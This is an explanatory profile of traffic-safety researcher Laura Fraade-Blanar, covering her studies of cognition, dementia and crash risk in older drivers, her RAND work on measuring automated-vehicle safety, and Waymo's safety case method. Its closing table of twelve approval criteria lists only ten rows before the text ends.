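# Laura Fraade-Blanar: from injury epidemiology and RAND to safety research at Waymo

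## Who is Laura Fraade-Blanar, and what did she study before automated vehicles?

Laura Fraade-Blanar is a public-health researcher who works on traffic safety. She earned her doctorate at the University of Washington with studies of injury among older drivers and older workers. She then worked on automated-vehicle policy at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and on safety research at Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. An automated vehicle (AV) has a system that performs the whole driving task, at least in the places and conditions its designers intended.

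Her doctoral research dealt only with human drivers. Crash counts were hard to interpret without knowing how much those people had driven, and the same problem arises when comparing AVs with human drivers.

### Education and early posts

According to her speaker biography in *Fighting for Safety* (2023), a Transportation Research Board conference session page, Fraade-Blanar holds bachelor's and master's degrees in public health from Johns Hopkins University and a PhD in public health from the University of Washington. Besides her time at RAND, she held safety research posts at Johns Hopkins Hospital, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. The biography has no dates for these posts.

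Her dissertation, *Older Adult Injury Risk Assessment in the Driving and Occupational Environments* (2016), gives the more exact name of her degree programme, Health Services. Its three studies all use the methods of injury epidemiology, which uses population data to study how often injuries occur, in whom and why. Beth Ebel, a professor of pediatrics, chaired the reading committee, and the other members were Jeanne Sears, Kwun Chuen Chan and Paul Crane. All four co-authored the three journal papers that came out of the work.

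While still a doctoral student, Fraade-Blanar explained the purpose of the driving research to the university's Institute of Translational Health Sciences (ITHS), which helped fund it. Older people who give up driving are more likely to become depressed and to enter a nursing home early, while a crash can kill them or someone else. In ITHS's *New Study Looks at the Role of Dementia in Accident Risk*, she called weighing these risks "a very complicated balancing act". She hoped specific numbers would help doctors and families talk about them, "because it's not as personal".

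### Cognition and crashes in drivers without dementia

Both driver studies are retrospective cohort studies, which use existing records. Researchers choose a group of people (the cohort), divide them by some characteristic, and use later records to count how often people in each subgroup had the outcome, here a crash. This design lets researchers study real crashes in large samples over long periods. But nobody assigned people to the subgroups, so the subgroups may differ in other ways that affect crashes. Researchers can adjust only for differences that were recorded, such as age or medication.

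Washington State builds its driver's licence numbers from the holder's name and date of birth, so the team could work out each participant's number and match health records to the state's licence and crash files.

In *Cognitive Decline and Older Driver Crash Risk* (2018), Fraade-Blanar, Ebel and colleagues studied whether weaker cognition raises crash risk even before a dementia diagnosis. They used data from 2002 to 2015 on 2,615 licensed drivers in the Adult Changes in Thought Study. That study follows members of Group Health, a Washington health maintenance organisation, from the age of 65, with examinations every two years. The team stopped following anyone who was diagnosed with dementia, died or let their licence lapse. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Fraade-Blanar worked on the study concept, data acquisition, statistical analysis and writing.

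The researchers measured cognition with the Cognitive Abilities Screening Instrument (CASI), a longer relative of the widely used Mini-Mental State Examination. It covers abilities including attention, memory, language and judgement. Raw scores run from 0 to 100, but a lost point means more decline in some parts of the scale than in others. The researchers therefore used scores from item response theory, a statistical method that puts the answers on an even scale. One unit on the new scale equals one standard deviation in the calibration group, so a one-unit gap between two drivers is fairly large.

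The team then divided each person's follow-up into periods of about two years and modelled the number of crashes in each period with a mixed-effects negative binomial regression. "Negative binomial" refers to a distribution for counts that vary more than the simplest count model allows, and "mixed-effects" means that each driver has their own baseline crash rate. The model adjusted for age, sex, education, race, eyesight, hearing, depression, alcohol problems, physical function, other illnesses and four classes of medication.

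Over an average of 6.7 years, 350 drivers (13%) crashed at least once. There were 422 police-reported crashes in all, or 23.4 per 1,000 driver-years. Each one-unit drop in cognitive score was associated with a 26% higher crash rate (incidence rate ratio 1.26), or about six extra crashes per 1,000 driver-years at the cohort's average rate.

The dissertation has a slightly different result, 1.28, but the difference is too small to matter. There, Fraade-Blanar had 2,638 drivers and used generalised estimating equations, which estimate the average effect across the population without giving each driver a separate baseline. The published paper gives two different 95% confidence intervals, 1.08 to 1.51 in the abstract and 1.07 to 1.48 in the results table. The first also appears in the dissertation's abstract, so it was probably left over from the earlier draft. Both intervals exclude 1, the value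 for no association. The university's citation of the paper lists an erratum from August 2019 but doesn't include its content.

Once the model included a driver's current score, decline since the previous visit added no detectable information about crash risk (rate ratio 1.10, interval 0.86 to 1.41). Fraade-Blanar and colleagues concluded that a single test, without earlier scores, could be enough to sort drivers by risk. This conclusion applies to groups; seven in eight of these drivers had no reported crash, and a doctor cannot tell from a 26% difference in rate which patient will have one. The University of Washington's *Study explores crash risk among older drivers* reported that the researchers wanted more research before anyone drew up concrete recommendations.

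### Diagnosed dementia and crashes

If weaker cognition goes with more crashes, drivers with dementia ought to crash more often still. The second study found the opposite.

For *Diagnosed dementia and the risk of motor vehicle crash among older drivers* (2018), Fraade-Blanar, Hansen and colleagues used Group Health's ordinary medical and pharmacy records, which gave them a much larger cohort of 29,730 licensed drivers aged 65 to 79. They counted crashes from 2003 to 2009 and looked for diagnoses as far back as 1999. A person entered the dementia group on the date of the first relevant diagnosis code or the first prescription for the anti-dementia drugs donepezil or memantine. By that rule, 827 people had dementia before the crash data began and another 886 developed it during the study.

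The team used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares the rates at which events happen in two groups over time. The result is a hazard ratio, where 1 means equal rates and 0.5 means one group has half the rate of the other. Their version allowed for repeat crashes and for changes in a person's status, so someone diagnosed in 2006 counted as undiagnosed before the diagnosis and as diagnosed after it.

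Drivers had 32 crashes in 3,546 driver-years after a diagnosis, or 9.0 per 1,000. Drivers without a diagnosis, or before one, had 1,385 crashes in 88,143 driver-years, or 15.7 per 1,000. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, depression, alcohol problems and medication, the hazard ratio was 0.56, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.95. The dissertation has the same ratio. Both versions also give an overall crash rate of 14.7 per 1,000 driver-years. Their counts give about 15.5, but this error does not affect the hazard ratio.

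A 44% lower crash rate is a large difference, but it is based on 32 crashes, and the follow-up analyses provided only weak evidence. The ratio was 0.50 among people in metropolitan centres and 0.88 elsewhere, where the interval ran from 0.30 to 2.62. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues had expected a gap of this sort because people in cities can more easily manage without a car. However, the difference between the two settings was not statistically significant, so the urban pattern is a suggestion at most. They also compared the year before diagnosis with the year after, looking for a drop in crashes as people cut back on driving. The ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.19 to 5.99, which is consistent with either a steep fall or a steep rise.

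### Why fewer crashes does not show safer driving

The missing information is exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Researchers usually count it in miles or driver-years. The dementia study had no data on miles driven, only driver-years from licence records. A person with a valid licence added a full driver-year for every year, whether they drove daily or had renewed the licence to use as identification.

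A crash rate per driver-year is the number of crashes per mile multiplied by the miles each driver covers in a year, so it can fall because people drive more safely or because they drive less. Suppose drivers without dementia have 14.7 crashes per 1,000 driver-years and cover 10,000 miles a year each, while drivers with dementia cover half that distance. With a hazard ratio of 0.56, drivers with dementia would have about 8.2 crashes per 1,000 driver-years.

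| Hypothetical group | Crashes per 1,000 driver-years | Miles per driver per year | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dementia | 14.7 | 10,000 | 1.47 |
| With dementia | 8.2 | 5,000 | 1.64 |

The second group has 44% fewer crashes per year but about 12% more per mile. The two groups would be equally risky per mile if the drivers with dementia drove 44% less.

That is close to what the few available studies of mileage suggest. Two small studies cited by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found that people with mild dementia reported driving 46% to 64% less than people with normal cognition. A third, with 18 patients, found 45% less. These figures are self-reported, and self-reports are unreliable in older drivers and perhaps more so in people with dementia. The hazard ratio is also imprecise. The drop in mileage needed for the risk per mile to match that of other drivers ranges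 from 67% at the low end of the confidence interval to 5% at the high end. The study therefore can't show which group drives more safely.

The researchers suspected that people with dementia had fewer crashes because they drove less, by their own choice or their families', and not because they drove safely. Road tests and simulators show that dementia impairs hazard perception, attention and decision-making, so the reduction in driving would have had to more than offset the loss of skill. Other research is consistent with this explanation. Studies of medical and police records in Western Australia and Quebec also found fewer crashes among people with dementia, and they too lacked data on how much people drove. A study that adjusted for weekly mileage found a lower crash rate among people with normal cognition, though it had only 38 participants. Results also depend on how crashes are counted.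 A 2007 systematic review, summarised in *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia*, found higher crash rates in every study that relied on caregivers' reports, but in only one of three that used state crash records.

Reduced driving may not be the whole explanation. People with dementia may fail to report a crash. Washington does not require a report when nobody is hurt and the damage is under $1,000, and the state's data leave out crashes in private car parks. The study's age limit of 79 also excluded many of the people most likely to have dementia.

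The cognition study also lacked mileage data, which probably biased its result in the other direction. If drivers with low scores were already driving less, the true increase in risk per mile would be greater than 26%. To check this, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues repeated the analysis on people who were more likely to be driving, such as those without a spouse to drive them and those who had no trouble with daily activities. The estimates barely changed, which is some reassurance, though the study had no mileage figures for these groups either. Differences in mileage could also explain why the two studies' results differ, since people with mild, undiagnosed problems have less reason to cut back on driving than people diagnosed with the disease, but neither dataset can show that this happened.

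Knowing how many miles people drove would not have been enough, because a high crash rate per mile can reflect the roads as much as the driver. *Advice for Elderly Drivers in a German Memory Clinic* calls this "low mileage bias". People who drive long distances do much of it on motorways, the safest roads, while people who drive little spend more of their time in complicated urban traffic. The dementia paper similarly notes that useful exposure data would cover the route and the weather as well as the distance, and suggests that later researchers collect it with phone applications, in-vehicle cameras and accelerometers.

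Fraade-Blanar later studied exposure directly. In *Cognitive Change and Driving Behavior among Older Drivers* (2018), she and James Smith used the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans, to examine how cognition affects driving habits, including whether people could drive and whether they had driven in the past month.

The dissertation's study of older workers drew on the same survey. In *Relating Older Workers' Injuries to the Mismatch Between Physical Ability and Job Demands* (2017), Fraade-Blanar, Sears and colleagues followed 5,586 workers aged 50 and over, who reported 22 injuries per 1,000 worker-years. The researchers rated each job's physical demands in two ways, using the worker's own answers and a US government database of occupations. Workers in demanding jobs who had trouble with the physical tasks had 2.21 to 3.91 times the injury risk of able workers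 in undemanding jobs, except that the difference was not statistically significant for heavy lifting as rated by the workers themselves.

By the time the dementia paper appeared in April 2018, she was at RAND. That September she wrote a short piece for the news site Axios on how automated vehicles could give older drivers independence.

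## What did she and her RAND colleagues propose for measuring automated-vehicle safety?

Fraade-Blanar's studies of older drivers had data on many crashes but none on miles driven. AV developers logged every mile, but their vehicles had driven too few to give a reliable crash rate. At RAND, she and her colleagues looked for evidence of safety that would be available sooner.

Fraade-Blanar was at RAND by 2017, when she led the project behind *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*. Its author note describes her as a postdoctoral fellow in the study of aging, supported by the National Institutes of Health. Her September 2018 Axios article listed the same fellowship and a post as adjunct researcher at RAND. She published RAND reports on AVs until 2020, but none of these sources gives exact dates for her time there.

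### How many miles would show that an AV is safe?

Nidhi Kalra, her co-author on the 2017 paper, led RAND's work on AV policy. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock calculated how far AVs would need to drive in ordinary traffic to show that they are safe.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, but only 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

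Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a death. At the human rate, R is 1 − 0.0000000109, or 0.9999999891. If each mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times. The test reaches 95% confidence when a vehicle with the human fatality rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) ≈ −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

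A fleet of 100 AVs driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. No known fleet was that large in 2016. Google had 55 vehicles, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

The figure of 275 million is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for two harder tests and for less severe events:

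| Test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show that the AV rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the AV rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to have an 80% chance of detecting an AV rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

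The mileage is a firmer result than the number of years, which depends on fleet size. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in about 14 years. But a developer would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before anyone knew their fatality rate.

The comparison also needs a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Kalra and Paddock used a national average that covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles. That average also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

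### Federal standards and exemptions

If developers cannot prove that AVs are safe before selling them, regulators have to decide how many to allow while evidence accumulates. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra addressed this question in 2017.

In the United States, states license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles. A new car must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, 73 rules on avoiding crashes, protecting people during them and limiting harm afterwards. Many of the rules assume a human driver who needs a steering wheel, mirrors and pedals, and a government review found that 33 of them refer to the driver. An AV without this equipment could fail the standards however well it drove. None of the rules covers how an automated system drives, so a car could also meet every standard and still drive unsafely.

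A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption from a safety standard. One type, for developing or testing new safety features, allows sales of up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with possible renewal. The manufacturer normally has to show that its design is at least as safe as the standard requires. That comparison is possible for a single part. For example, NHTSA let three manufacturers move a motorcycle's rear brake control from the foot to the left hand. It is not possible for an automated driving system, because the standards contain no equivalent. Congress was then considering much higher limits, including an immediate rise to 100,000 vehicles a year per exemption.

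Fraade-Blanar and Kalra recommended a separate system based on how AVs perform. A developer would first give NHTSA evidence from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. NHTSA would then allow a small number of vehicles on the road and raise the cap each time the fleet met a safety target, until no cap was needed. They compared this to drug trials, which enrol more people as evidence of safety builds up.

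They illustrated the idea with a first cap of 5,000 vehicles. At 12,000 miles each, these would drive 60 million miles in a year, which they considered enough to detect a 10% improvement in crashes or a 15% improvement in injuries. With 20,000 vehicles and 240 million miles, they expected to detect a fall in deaths of more than 55%. They seem to have read these percentages off Kalra and Paddock's chart. The formula behind the chart gives about 19% for injuries and 62% for deaths, and a fleet with exactly that improvement would pass the test only half the time. They presented the numbers as illustrations, not proposed limits, so the errors do little to weaken their argument, but each stage would take longer than the paper suggests.

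RAND paid for the paper from donations and its own income. Kalra disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, an AV start-up he had co-founded, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work.

### The 2018 framework

*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) set out what a system of rising caps could use as measures while crashes are still too few to judge safety by. Marjory Blumenthal, a senior policy researcher at RAND, led the project. The other authors were Kalra and James Anderson, who had been the first author of RAND's guide to AVs for policymakers.

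They defined safety as eliminating, minimising or managing harm to the public, mainly harm to people. Elsewhere in the report, they defined it as a vehicle's ability to operate without harming passengers or other road users. Read strictly, the second definition allows no harm. The first fits the rest of the report better, because the researchers expected AVs to crash sometimes. Neither definition sets an acceptable level of harm.

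The framework covers AVs that drive themselves only under certain conditions, such as particular streets, speeds or weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Evidence about such a vehicle can come from three settings:

- **Simulation** puts nobody at risk, so developers can test what happens when a toddler runs into the road. The results are only as good as the simulated world, and sensors are hard to simulate accurately.
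- **Closed courses** test the real vehicle, with dummies in place of people. They cannot reproduce the unpredictability of dense traffic.
- **Public roads** give the most realistic evidence but put other people at risk. Those people have not agreed to take part, unlike patients in a drug trial. The authors treated driving with and without a human safety driver separately, because a safety driver can step in.

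They also divided an AV's life into development, demonstration and deployment. During development, the company looks for faults and fixes them, so failures are useful. During deployment, the public uses the vehicle. In the proposed demonstration stage between them, the company would show outsiders that a fairly stable version could handle its ODD. Ideally, all companies would follow the same test protocol, perhaps with a third party or a state motor vehicle department involved. The authors warned that companies would design their vehicles to pass the test, and that passing would show at best that a vehicle was "not unsafe".

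The same measurement can mean different things depending on the setting and stage. If a crash causes $5,000 of damage in simulation, for example, that figure is the developer's estimate. On a closed course, the figure is still partly a guess because the vehicle hits a balloon car. On a public road, the damage is real, but during testing a safety driver may have prevented other crashes that the AV would have caused.

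### Leading measures and roadmanship

Lagging measures count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, injuries or deaths, while leading measures track driving behaviour before any crash, such as hard braking or following too closely. Leading measures need far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's method, estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. If a risky manoeuvre happened once every 1,000 miles, an AV would need 96,000 miles, compared with 8.8 billion for deaths. Where even leading events were too few, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recommended studying each one as a case instead of calculating a rate.

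California already requires companies to report one leading measure, disengagements, which occur when a human takes over from the automated system or the system hands over control. The number depends on how cautious the safety driver is, and a company can lower it by encouraging drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. Fraade-Blanar and her colleagues therefore considered disengagements a poor measure during development but a more useful one during demonstration, when a takeover may mean that the AV is not ready.

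Traffic violations, or infractions, are another possible measure. Human drivers with more violations tend to have more crashes later, especially if the violations involve failing to yield or ignoring signals. But breaking a rule is sometimes the safest choice, as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a collision.

Fraade-Blanar and her RAND colleagues proposed measuring roadmanship, which means driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to hazards that others create. They wanted to measure it with physical quantities such as distance and speed, and to account for both the written and unwritten rules of the road. The measure also had to distinguish whoever caused a danger from whoever reacted to it. If another car cuts in sharply, an AV ends up following too closely through no fault of its own, which would wrongly register as bad driving in a simple count of hard braking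 or short gaps.

The closest existing idea to roadmanship was the safety envelope, a buffer around the vehicle. Analysts would record how often something entered the buffer, who was responsible, and how quickly the vehicle restored the gap. One model for setting the boundaries, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has rules for keeping a safe distance ahead and to the side, giving way, and slowing down where something blocks the view. The car industry had no agreed definition of these envelopes in 2018, so roadmanship was still a list of requirements for a measure that nobody had built. Waymo researchers later developed a related concept, drivership.

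Software updates complicate any such measure, because old miles may tell little about a new version. If analysts started again after each update, they might never collect enough data. The authors suggested a weighted average:

new average = W × latest result + (1 − W) × previous average

If a vehicle had averaged 10 violations per 1,000 miles and its latest result was 5, a weight W of 0.6 would give it a score of 7. A second result of 5 would lower the score to 5.8. The average reflects an improvement gradually, and it is equally slow to reflect an update that makes driving worse.

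### Uber's sponsorship

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, asked RAND for the framework in summer 2017 and paid for it. The Transportation Research Board's catalogue record for *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* lists the division as a corporate author.

Some of the advice from Fraade-Blanar and her colleagues suited developers. They told regulators and the public to focus on whether testing endangered people rather than on how well a company's technology was progressing. They also argued, with good reasons, against using disengagements during development, although these were almost the only safety figures then available to the public. They acknowledged that the figures might remain useful until companies adopted a demonstration stage. They also recommended steps that demanded more of the industry, including common test protocols and data-sharing.

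The researchers also consulted Uber's competitors, government officials and two safety organisations, and one of the two formal reviewers came from outside RAND. The funding could have influenced which questions the researchers asked and whose ideas they heard most, but it could not have biased findings about Uber's vehicles, because the report has none.

### Do leading measures predict harm?

A leading measure is useful only if vehicles that score better go on to cause less harm. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recognised this but had no AV data to test it with. Their best evidence was the link between violations and later crashes in human drivers, and they cautioned that it might not apply to automated systems. For example, a person may often brake hard because of distraction, while an AV may do so because it mistakes shadows for obstacles, which has different consequences.

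Blumenthal explained the problem with using hard braking as a safety measure in a 2021 slide presentation, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*. An AV may brake hard when there is a real danger or when there is none, and it may also fail to brake when it should. Suppose two AVs each meet 100 hazards that call for hard braking. The first brakes hard for all 100 and another 50 times for no reason. The second never brakes needlessly, but it fails to brake for 10 of the hazards and crashes each time. The second has 90 hard-braking events to the first one's 150, so it looks safer on this measure despite its 10 crashes.

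Unnecessary braking can also cause harm. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted in their essay *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that AVs usually stop when confused, and that more than half of the AV crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision.

To check a leading measure, researchers have to compare it with later crashes, but they lacked those data for AVs. They could start with minor crashes, which happen most often. However, a measure that predicts minor crashes may not predict deaths, and checking it against deaths would require the large number of miles that leading measures were meant to make unnecessary.

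In 2018 there was no human benchmark for roadmanship or violations, because ordinary cars did not record them. The authors suggested collecting this data by fitting instruments to the cars of representative drivers. Without a benchmark, leading measures could help a developer compare versions of its own software, but could not show that an AV drives better than a person.

### *Safe Enough* and the question of a threshold

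According to RAND's summary of *Safe Enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2020), Uber returned in summer 2019 to ask how anyone could establish that an AV was acceptably safe. The report analysed three approaches. The first is measurement, which covers the leading and lagging measures above. The second is processes, the steps a developer takes to build a safe vehicle, such as following technical standards. Processes can partly make up for weak measurements, but much of the evidence stays inside the company. The third is thresholds, which set the level of safety an AV must reach.

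A threshold might require an AV to be safer than a human driver, as safe as the technology allows, or good enough to meet an absolute goal such as zero deaths. Blumenthal considered the human comparison strong in concept but weak in practice, because there is little data on people driving in the same ODD. She rated absolute goals as weak in concept but strong in practice, and described the technology-based threshold as still in development. She recommended that developers combine the approaches and use both measurements and processes as evidence at each successive goal.

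Koopman and Widen argue that beating a human threshold for overall risk is also not enough, because AVs must avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Total deaths could fall, for example, while more pedestrians died. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman adds that a faulty software update could undo an earlier statistical success.

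The researchers also surveyed members of the American Life Panel, a standing panel of consumers, about what would persuade them that AVs were safe. Respondents saw different combinations of evidence from eight sources. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down symbols indicated whether each source strongly or mostly showed that AVs were safe or unsafe, and a source could also have no information. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each source influenced people's responses, and also asked people to rank the sources directly.

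| Source of evidence | Rank by estimated influence | Rank given by respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AV crash rate | 1 | 1 |
| State or local government position | 2 | 6 |
| Federal government position | 3 | 5 |
| AV near-miss rate | 4 | 4 |
| Federal vehicle requirements | 5 | 3 |
| Safety advocacy group's position | 6 | 2 |
| Friends and family | 7 | 7 |
| AV company's position | 8 | 8 |

State and local government influenced people more than they realised, and safety groups influenced them less than they realised. The crash rate was the most persuasive evidence, but it takes the longest to establish. Near misses, a leading measure, came fourth on both lists. Companies came last on both, although they hold most of the data. The rankings do not show how far apart the sources were, and reacting to symbols in a survey differs from deciding whether to ride in an AV.

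### Public trust

In their essay, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar argued that the public would expect AVs to be at least as safe as ordinary cars, and that competition between companies made this harder to demonstrate. A company that competes on safety has a reason to keep its tests secret, and may not survive if it publishes its failures. In their voluntary safety reports for the US Department of Transportation, companies emphasised their strengths. Buyers could not tell from marketing terms such as "autopilot" what a system could do.

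The essay proposed that companies share safety information while continuing to compete on everything else. They would agree on common measures and a common way to describe ODDs, and hold regular demonstrations for regulators, safety advocates and potential customers. They would also report the details of every crash to regulators and to each other. The essay gave the example of aviation, where people can voluntarily report safety problems without being punished.

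Trust in driverless cars remains a problem. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), which has asked the same set of questions about vehicle automation in its national survey since 2019, found that people had become less comfortable with fully automated taxis and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The trend does not show why. The questions also concerned vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere, whereas the RAND framework covered AVs limited to a particular ODD.

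## What is her role at Waymo, and how did she help to write its safety case method?

At Waymo, Fraade-Blanar has worked on how a company decides that its vehicles are safe enough to carry passengers without a human driver. Her earlier research at RAND examined how outsiders could judge an AV's safety.

The earliest record of her at Waymo is a 2022 symposium biography in TRB's *Special Thanks to our Speakers*, which describes her as a senior safety researcher working on the epidemiology of motor vehicle safety. Her last RAND report on AVs came out in 2020, so she probably moved between 2020 and 2022. TRB gave her the same title in July 2023, and no later source gives a title. Two papers from 2025 list her at Waymo: *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), from February, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), from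 May, which is the latest record of her at the company.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Other industries have long used them, often after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In the terms used in RAND's *Safe Enough*, a safety case combines measurements with evidence about a developer's processes.

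Waymo published its safety case method in March 2023 as *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Francesca Favarò led the company's Safety Best Practices team and managed the development of its safety case, according to her 2023 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The paper lists Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Scott Schnelle as its primary authors and six others as having made considerable contributions. It does not specify what each person contributed, so readers cannot attribute any particular idea to Fraade-Blanar alone.

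Waymo also had a policy interest in safety cases. In April 2021 it had proposed that US regulation of AVs begin with manufacturers certifying their own. In *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, it argued that safety cases would show regulators why each developer considered its system ready.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that any remaining risk is acceptable by society's norms. Automotive standards define safety this way, and US law also requires vehicles to meet this definition. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, so people might accept scraped bumpers at a rate they would never accept for deaths.

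Like RAND's 2018 framework, this definition allows for some harm but doesn't specify how much. Favaro acknowledged that no agreed benchmark for AV safety existed. Developers therefore have to set their own acceptance criteria, which state when a risk is acceptable, and validation targets, the values that show a system has met those criteria. For example, a criterion might require an AV to crash no more often than human drivers on comparable roads, and the target would then be a specific crash rate. Whether a system counts as safe enough depends largely on which criteria and targets the company chooses.

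### Hazards and the five dimensions

Favarò and colleagues divided the possible sources of harm into three groups:

- **Architectural hazards** come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor.
- **Behavioural hazards** come from the way the AV drives, such as getting too close to other road users.
- **In-service operational hazards** come from running the service, such as an intruder gaining access to a vehicle.

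The groups overlap, and a hazard in one group may have a remedy in another. For instance, an AV can compensate for a blocked view by slowing down.

A hazard leads to harm only under certain conditions. For example, a pedestrian is hurt because of a blind spot only if they are standing in it and nobody reacts in time to prevent the collision. Developers can take measurements at any point between the hazard and the harm. Leading measures come from near the start of this sequence, and lagging measures come from the end.

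For behavioural hazards, the team set out five dimensions that a complete set of acceptance criteria should cover. No single test covers all five. The table includes what one Waymo method, collision avoidance testing, covers.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Coverage of collision avoidance testing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | How much harm could result | Low to potentially high, with weaker evidence at the high end |
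| Conflict role | Whether the AV starts a dangerous situation or responds to one | Responding only |
| Behavioural capability | Obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions |
| Functionality status | Whether the system is working normally or has a fault | Working normally |
| Level of aggregation | Whether the criterion applies to single events or overall performance | Overall performance |

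The conflict role makes the distinction that the RAND researchers had wanted in a measure of roadmanship. Waymo's team defined the initiator as the road user who first does something surprising that another must respond to in order to avoid a conflict. The initiator is not necessarily the one legally at fault.

The researchers rated severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for the most severe. They left out years of life lost, disability and quality of life, which are common public health measures, but said developers could add them.

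The level of aggregation matters because an AV with a low overall crash rate could still handle one kind of junction badly. Examining a single mistake would reveal the fault but not how often it occurs. The team therefore wanted criteria for both overall performance and individual events.

### One claim from start to finish

Collision avoidance testing puts the AV in conflicts that other road users start and compares its response with that of a model driver. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a person who is sober and always watching the danger, so it is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's system outperformed the model in simulated tests.

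The acceptance criterion is that the AV must do at least as well as the model across chosen groups of scenarios and road users. The safety case includes the claim that this criterion is a suitable way to judge predicted driverless performance within the limits in the table. The two supporting claims are that the criterion is reasonable and that the tests provide credible evidence that the AV meets it.

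Favarò and colleagues proposed a Case Credibility Assessment to check claims of this kind. To show that the criterion is reasonable, the safety case must justify both the comparison with an attentive driver and the score the AV has to reach. It must also show that all the criteria together support the main claim, because this test cannot reveal whether the AV starts conflicts itself.

Reviewers check the evidence separately, asking whether the engineering is sound, whether staff follow the test procedure consistently, and whether the scenarios represent the conditions in which the AV will drive. The company then uses internal audits and monitoring to check that its practice matches the safety case.

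In the scoring method described in the 2025 paper, each scenario counts for or against the AV depending on whether the AV does better or worse than the model on collisions and their severity. In a simplified example, a group has 100 scenarios and only collisions count. The AV avoids eight collisions that the model does not, but crashes in three scenarios where the model avoids a collision. The two match in the other 89. The AV comes out five ahead, but that total could hide a specific weakness if all three of its extra crashes involve cyclists emerging from behind parked vans. Waymo reduces this problem by scoring collisions with vehicles separately from those with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It also uses other methods to examine individual events.

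### From prediction to observation

These tests happen before a new version carries passengers, so the claim is a prediction. The 2023 paper places it within a "safety determination lifecycle" of development, readiness review and monitoring after launch.

During development, engineers identify hazards and design ways to control them. At the readiness review, the company uses tests, simulation and data from earlier releases to predict how the new one will perform in particular places and at a particular scale. After launch, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Favarò and colleagues expected it to take years to gain high confidence in lagging measures, which fits Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculations. The company therefore has to approve each release before it has enough crash data to confirm the prediction.

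### The twelve approval criteria

The May 2025 paper, with Fraade-Blanar as third author, describes the readiness review in more detail. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds such reviews before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and the introduction of new vehicle platforms. Reviewers use twelve criteria:

| Hazards covered | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
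|---|---|---|
| All three groups | System safety | The causes of each hazard, their probability and the worst plausible harm |
| All three groups | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to its requirements |
| All three groups | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks rated above "very low" on time |
| All three groups | Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks and leads to action |
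| Architectural | Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and the possible harm |
| Architectural and behavioural | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug found on the road or in simulation |
| Behavioural | Collision avoidance testing | Performance against the model driver |
| Behavioural | Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
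| Behavioural | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that need recovery |
| Behavioural | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
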